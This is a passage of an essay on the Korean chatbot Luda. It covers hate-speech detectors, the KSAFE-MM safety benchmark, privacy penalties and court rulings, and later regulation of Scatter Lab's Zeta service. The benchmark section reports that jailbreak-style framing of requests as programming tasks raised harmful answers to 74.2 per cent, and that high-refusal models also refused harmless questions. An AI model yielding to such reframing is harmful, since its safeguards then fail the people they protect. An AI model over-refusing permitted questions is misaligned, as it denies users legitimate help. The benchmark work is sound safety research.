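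Park and colleagues then trained three language models to predict the labels. The best, an ELECTRA model, reached an F1 score of 0.963, and the other two scored 0.955 and 0.953. F1 combines the share of flagged cases that were offensive with the share of offensive cases that the model flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

These scores are high, but they may overstate how well the models perform on the subjects that caused the controversy over Luda. More than 57,000 samples are labeled for insults and only 838 for sexual orientation. The researchers report a single F1 score per model, without separate results for each label, so poor performance on the rarer kinds of hatred could easily go unnoticed.

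Go and colleagues found that discriminatory remarks in private chats like Luda's, unlike those in news comments, tended to run over several messages. "I really hate that" is harmless by itself but hateful in reply to a question about lesbians. A detector that checks one sentence at a time would miss it, however well it was trained. Detectors became more necessary when Scatter Lab relaunched Luda in October 2022 with a model that, as Seungjin Lee reports, generates its sentences in real time. The company could no longer remove offensive replies from a fixed list beforehand.

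Luda appears in a different role in *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, May 2026), a Korean safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images. The benchmark contains 14,135 samples in eleven risk categories. To find Korean topics, the researchers gave an AI model a list of 98 social issues and posts from DC Inside, had it propose 550 topics, and checked these by hand. One example is a person who confesses love to Luda and becomes obsessively attached to it as if it were a real partner. *KSAFE-MM* classifies this as anthropomorphism, its category for claims that AI has feelings, consciousness or human-like rights. It has a separate category for hate but does not use Luda as the example there.

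One example among more than 500 topics does not show that such attachment is common, but it suggests that five years later Luda was still familiar enough to serve as an example of a risk, though no longer the one Lee Jae-woong had complained about.

Kim and colleagues tested twelve models, many of them small or low-cost, and counted how often each gave a harmful answer. On the Korean-specific part of the benchmark, the rates ranged from 10.4 per cent for HyperCLOVA X THINK, made by the Korean company Naver, to 48.6 per cent for a version of Google's Gemma. The exact figures depend heavily on the grading. Two AI judges graded the answers, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge marked it so. When both had to agree, the average rate fell from 30.9 to 13.8 per cent, although the safest and least safe models stayed the same.

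The same Gemma model gave harmful answers to 13.4 per cent of plain requests, but to 74.2 per cent when the researchers steered it by presenting the request as a programming task. Developers in 2026 therefore still had to plan for users who try to get round the safeguards, as Luda's users did.

A model can easily score well by refusing to answer. HyperCLOVA X THINK refused 51 per cent of the Korean requests, and Kim and colleagues found that models with high refusal rates on their benchmark also tended to refuse harmless questions on another. A chatbot built to refuse this way would not insult lesbians, but it might also refuse to discuss them.

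## Regulation and innovation, from the 2021 fine to the 2026 parliamentary audit

On 13 January 2021, the day after Luda went offline, four civil society groups called on the PIPC to investigate Scatter Lab thoroughly and penalise it strictly for using personal information without permission. The groups were Lawyers for a Democratic Society (known as Minbyun), People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, the Progress Network Center and the Information Rights Research Institute. Choi Seok-jin reported their statement in *Minbyun and People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy Urge Thorough Investigation*.

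Namgung Whon of Kakao Games had taken the other side two days earlier, when he worried that regulation would stifle innovation. He and the groups were partly addressing different issues. Namgung was defending a chatbot whose opinions people disliked, while the groups were objecting to the company's use of private messages and asking the PIPC to enforce an existing Korean privacy law. Someone could consistently support both leaving fictional characters alone and punishing the misuse of data.

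In March 2021, while the Luda investigation was still under way, PIPC chairman Yoon Jong-in defended a plan to raise the penalties for privacy violations. According to Asia Economy's *Personal Information Protection Commission Chair*, he argued that penalties far below Europe's could put Korean companies at an unfair disadvantage, and he pointed to existing laws that set fines at 3 per cent of total sales.

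Some users went to court. Kang reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 people had signed up on a website for joint lawsuits by the evening of 21 January. In February, digital rights groups and lawyers reportedly also petitioned the National Human Rights Commission, a separate state body, but the outcome of the petition is unclear. The commission issued human rights guidelines on AI in April 2022, though the date alone is not evidence that the petition led to them. According to the Korea Legislation Research Institute's summary, the guidelines cover discrimination, the duty to explain an AI system's decisions and assessments of its effect on human rights. A ban on discrimination would be relevant to Luda's remarks about disabled people.

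### The penalty of April 2021

On 28 April 2021, the PIPC announced that it had found eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act and ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, about 93,000 US dollars. Jo lists a fine of 55.5 million won and a penalty of 47.8 million. Some accounts give a total of 133 million, which does not match the two parts. The error probably comes from misreading the correct sum as written in Korean, "1 *eok* 330 *man*" (100 million plus 3.3 million).

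The most important finding was that Scatter Lab had no valid consent. The Seoul law firm Shin & Kim also lists a finding that the company had shared KakaoTalk messages from the response database without pseudonymising them. The sentences on GitHub broke a narrower rule, which bars a company that gives pseudonymised data to others from including anything that could identify a particular person.

Yoon said that even the experts had disagreed and that the PIPC had debated the case more intensely than any before it. In a summary quoted by the Future of Privacy Forum, he said companies may not take information collected for one service and use it indiscriminately without clearly telling people and getting their explicit consent. Companies can therefore still train AI on private messages if they ask properly. A plainer sentence on the sign-up screen might have been enough for the person who uploaded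 a conversation, but it is harder to see how it could have covered the other person in the conversation.

The 2021 fine was small, at about 170 won (15 US cents) for each of the 600,000 people whose messages Scatter Lab used, and less than 2 per cent of what investors had put into the company. It would be hard to argue that a fine of this size could stifle an industry.

Businesses had more reason to worry about what the decision meant for their own data. Shin & Kim wrote in May 2021 that tension was rising in the industry, and expected considerable regulatory risk for companies that train AI on "unstructured" data such as text, voices, photographs and video. Names are harder to remove from a chat log than from a spreadsheet, where a company can delete the whole column. The PIPC seems to have recognised this difficulty, since it also promised AI companies a checklist for protecting personal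 information and on-site advice.

### The judgment of June 2025

The lawsuit took more than four years. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled for the users, finding that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. The company had argued in its defence that it had pseudonymised the messages sufficiently and that training a chatbot was "scientific research".

*Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), explains that Korean law lets a company use personal data without consent for purposes including scientific research, provided that the data are pseudonymised. A company that fails to pseudonymise the data properly loses this exemption, even if its purpose is scientific. In the European Union, pseudonymisation is mainly an added safeguard, and a company training AI must first find another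 legal basis for using the data.

The court rejected both defences, according to Hogan Lovells. The first rejection is unsurprising given the PIPC's findings on the training data. The research defence was stronger, because Scatter Lab did do research in the ordinary sense. It trained and tested language models and published some of them. But it also released Luda to the public as a product. If building a product counted as research whenever the engineers learned something from it, almost any AI company could use personal data without consent.

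The court awarded between 100,000 and 400,000 won per person (roughly 70 to 290 US dollars), according to Wooyoung Lee (2025) in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*. With 300 plaintiffs, Scatter Lab would owe at most 120 million won, not much more than the PIPC's penalty. If all 600,000 users had received the smallest award, it would have owed 60 billion won. The company appealed within about a month, so the awards may still change.

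Both rulings were about data, so neither the PIPC nor the court had to decide whether a company may give a chatbot the persona of a 20-year-old woman, or what it owes to people the chatbot insults. A version of Luda trained on properly licensed film scripts could have said the same things about lesbians without breaking any of the rules at issue.

### Self-regulation and the AI Basic Act

For several years those questions were left largely to Scatter Lab. In August 2022 the company published an ethics checklist written with a state research institute, and two months later it relaunched Luda.

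The checklist was useful because it put on record how the company prepared its data, which critics such as Oh could then examine. But Scatter Lab helped choose the questions and faced no penalty for a poor answer. Oh's objection that the company reduced a question of design to one of engineering is persuasive about Luda's persona, but less so about the insults, because fixing those was in large part an engineering problem.

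The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026, introducing binding rules on AI in general. As passed, it requires companies to tell users in advance that a service runs on generative AI and to label its output. Heavier duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply only to "high-impact" AI in listed fields such as health care, hiring and lending. The list does not include companion chatbots. Luda's users already knew they were talking to an AI, and the main duty of a company running a similar service is to disclose that.

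The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won, less than a third of what Scatter Lab paid in 2021 under the privacy law. Jeon Chang-bae, who had called for Luda's suspension in 2021, described the Act's penalties as a slap on the wrist in an interview with Park Sang-hyuk (2026), *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야* ("Korea regulates AI less than the US and China").

There is no good evidence that the Act resulted from the Luda affair. By the time the Assembly passed it, ChatGPT had been out for two years and the European Union had adopted its own AI law, so lawmakers had plenty of other reasons to act.

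### Zeta and the parliamentary audits

By 2026 the argument had moved on to Zeta, a newer Scatter Lab service. Users chat or act out stories with AI characters, and can invent their own characters and situations. Lee Na-yeon of ZDNet Korea reported that Zeta averaged 1.29 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, the most of any Korean service of its kind and well above Luda's total for its whole first run.

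Zeta is also harder to check in advance than Luda was, because users write many of the personas and the model composes its replies during the chat.

Lawmakers were mainly worried about minors. They first called Kim Jong-yoon as a witness in the 2025 parliamentary audit, the National Assembly's yearly inspection of government, over fears that teenagers were seeing sexual or violent conversations on Zeta. The committee's session broke down before anyone could question him. In 2026 the science and communications committee summoned him for 12 October and the education committee for 23 October. He missed both sessions, citing business abroad. The company told Lee Na-yeon that a prearranged trip, to a forum in Japan, made the second absence unavoidable.

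On the day of the first missed session, Scatter Lab announced that before the end of the year it would limit minors by default to three hours of use a day and 100,000 won (about 70 US dollars) of spending a month. Lee Na-yeon (2026), in *韓 캐릭터챗 쌍두마차, 청소년 이용에 안전장치 건다* ("Korea's two leading character-chat services add safeguards for teenagers"), reports that Scatter Lab's rival Wrtn had announced the same limits for its service Crack a month earlier. Wrtn would let teenagers exceed them with a guardian's consent. Scatter Lab said it had studied how other digital services protect minors and had talked to ministries and other companies, so it may not have drawn up the policy just for the audit.

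The limits deal with only part of the problem. Teenagers could still use Zeta for about 90 hours a month, and a time limit does not change what its characters say. Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) ("Zeta plans limits for teenagers after controversy over minors and sexual content") describes a different complaint, that Zeta had generated sexual conversations involving characters who were minors. Limiting teenagers' screen time would not stop an adult from creating such a character. The company also promised a system to block harmful conversations, which is more relevant to this complaint.

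Zeta already had a "safe mode" as its default and allowed only verified adults to use a less restricted mode. Korea's media and communications standards commission nevertheless found sexual images and descriptions of sex on some AI chat services during its monitoring. It did not publicly name the services. In October it met fifteen operators and asked them to separate adult content clearly and to check ages through users' mobile phone accounts instead of relying on the age users enter. In November it notified several companies, including Scatter Lab and Wrtn, that it would consider classifying their services as media harmful to young people. Lee Na-yeon (2026) reports in *'19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐* ("Review of 'adults-only' character chats is imminent") that the commission was still collecting the companies' views and had not made a decision.

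On 7 November, Scatter Lab announced that new users could no longer download Zeta from Apple's App Store. Existing users could keep using the app, and new users could use the website. Apple was about to require a rating of at least 18 for apps in which a virtual companion has sexual or romantic exchanges with users, and several foreign chat apps had disappeared from the store in October. A connection to the Zeta halt is plausible, but Wrtn's apps stayed available. Scatter Lab said that Apple had given no specific reason and that it believed the halt was related to user-protection standards in overseas markets.

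Ten days later the company set up a "trust and safety" team, which Edaily reports Kim would lead himself. Scatter Lab said it would put half of its main AI developers to work on models that check content and conversations. It planned to review each story when a user writes it, when it is released and when the service displays it, and to give it an age rating. This is a much larger commitment than the 2022 checklist, if the company keeps to it. The plan is still mostly engineering, but on a service where users invent the characters, the company has to build its decisions about acceptable characters into software. The line Oh drew between design and engineering is therefore less clear here than it was for Luda.

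### A separate law to protect users

On 30 November 2026, Democratic Party lawmaker Lee Ju-hee hosted a debate on whether AI services need a separate user-protection law. Nam Hyuk-woo (2026) covered it in *이주희 의원 "AI 정서적 의존·에이전트 위험, 실효성 있는 보호 체계 마련할 것"* ("Lawmaker Lee Ju-hee promises effective protection from AI risks").

Kwon Eun-jung, a professor at Gachon University, made the main case for a separate law. Older internet rules assume that harmful material is public, so someone can find and remove it. Conversations with a chatbot are private, and emotional dependence builds up over weeks, with no single message for a regulator to delete. Kwon concluded that the law should regulate how companies design their services, and that amending the AI Basic Act, the privacy law and others one by one would not be enough. For "relational" AI, which would include companion chatbots, Kwon proposed limits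 on designs that encourage dependence and a duty to direct users in crisis to professional help. The state would set basic principles and minimum standards, companies, users and others would work out detailed codes of conduct, and the state would step in if those codes failed.

Kim Ha-na, a lawyer, pointed out that injured users can rarely prove that the company was at fault or that its fault caused the harm, because the company holds the design documents and the logs. Kim wanted companies to keep records of conversations and let users see them. For high-risk services, Kim proposed easing the burden of proof for victims or shifting it to the company. Kim also wanted organisations to be able to sue for damages on behalf of victims. The Luda lawsuit lends some support to this last proposal, since only a few hundred of the 600,000 people affected had come forward at the start.

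Industry speakers said they shared the aim but worried about duplicating existing laws and about how to divide responsibility between the company that develops a model and the one that offers it to the public. Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association argued that more legal duties do not necessarily improve protection, and that government, companies and users should first find out which measures reduce the risk.

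Han has a point about evidence, since nobody at the debate, as Nam reports it, cited a study showing that a three-hour limit or a ban on certain designs makes teenagers better off. The events of that autumn can also support either side. Scatter Lab tightened its rules without a new law, under pressure from lawmakers, a regulator and perhaps an app store. But it did so after two years of public controversy, and a smaller company that the Assembly doesn't summon might feel no such pressure.

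Oh Byung-il, head of the civil society group Digital Justice Network, worried instead that to keep minors out, a service would have to check everyone's age and so collect more personal information about all its users. That is a serious drawback given Scatter Lab's record. Oh also asked why the law should protect only teenagers, since addictive design affects adults too. Kim Hwi-hong, a researcher at the state institute that organised the debate, suggested limiting time on the features most likely to cause overuse rather than on whole services.

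Jeon Chang-bae took a position between the two camps when Park Sang-hyuk interviewed him the next day, mainly about students cheating with AI in the university entrance exam. Jeon now chairs the International AI Ethics Association. In 2021 he spoke for the Korea Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, which may be the same body under an earlier name, since he has chaired both. He wanted to start with voluntary guidelines, because he thought the law could not cover everything, and to add binding rules where guidelines fail to prevent harm. He also proposed a national AI ethics committee under the prime minister's office.

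He stressed prevention above all, but the Luda affair is awkward for that position because the government's ethical standards of December 2020 prevented none of what followed.
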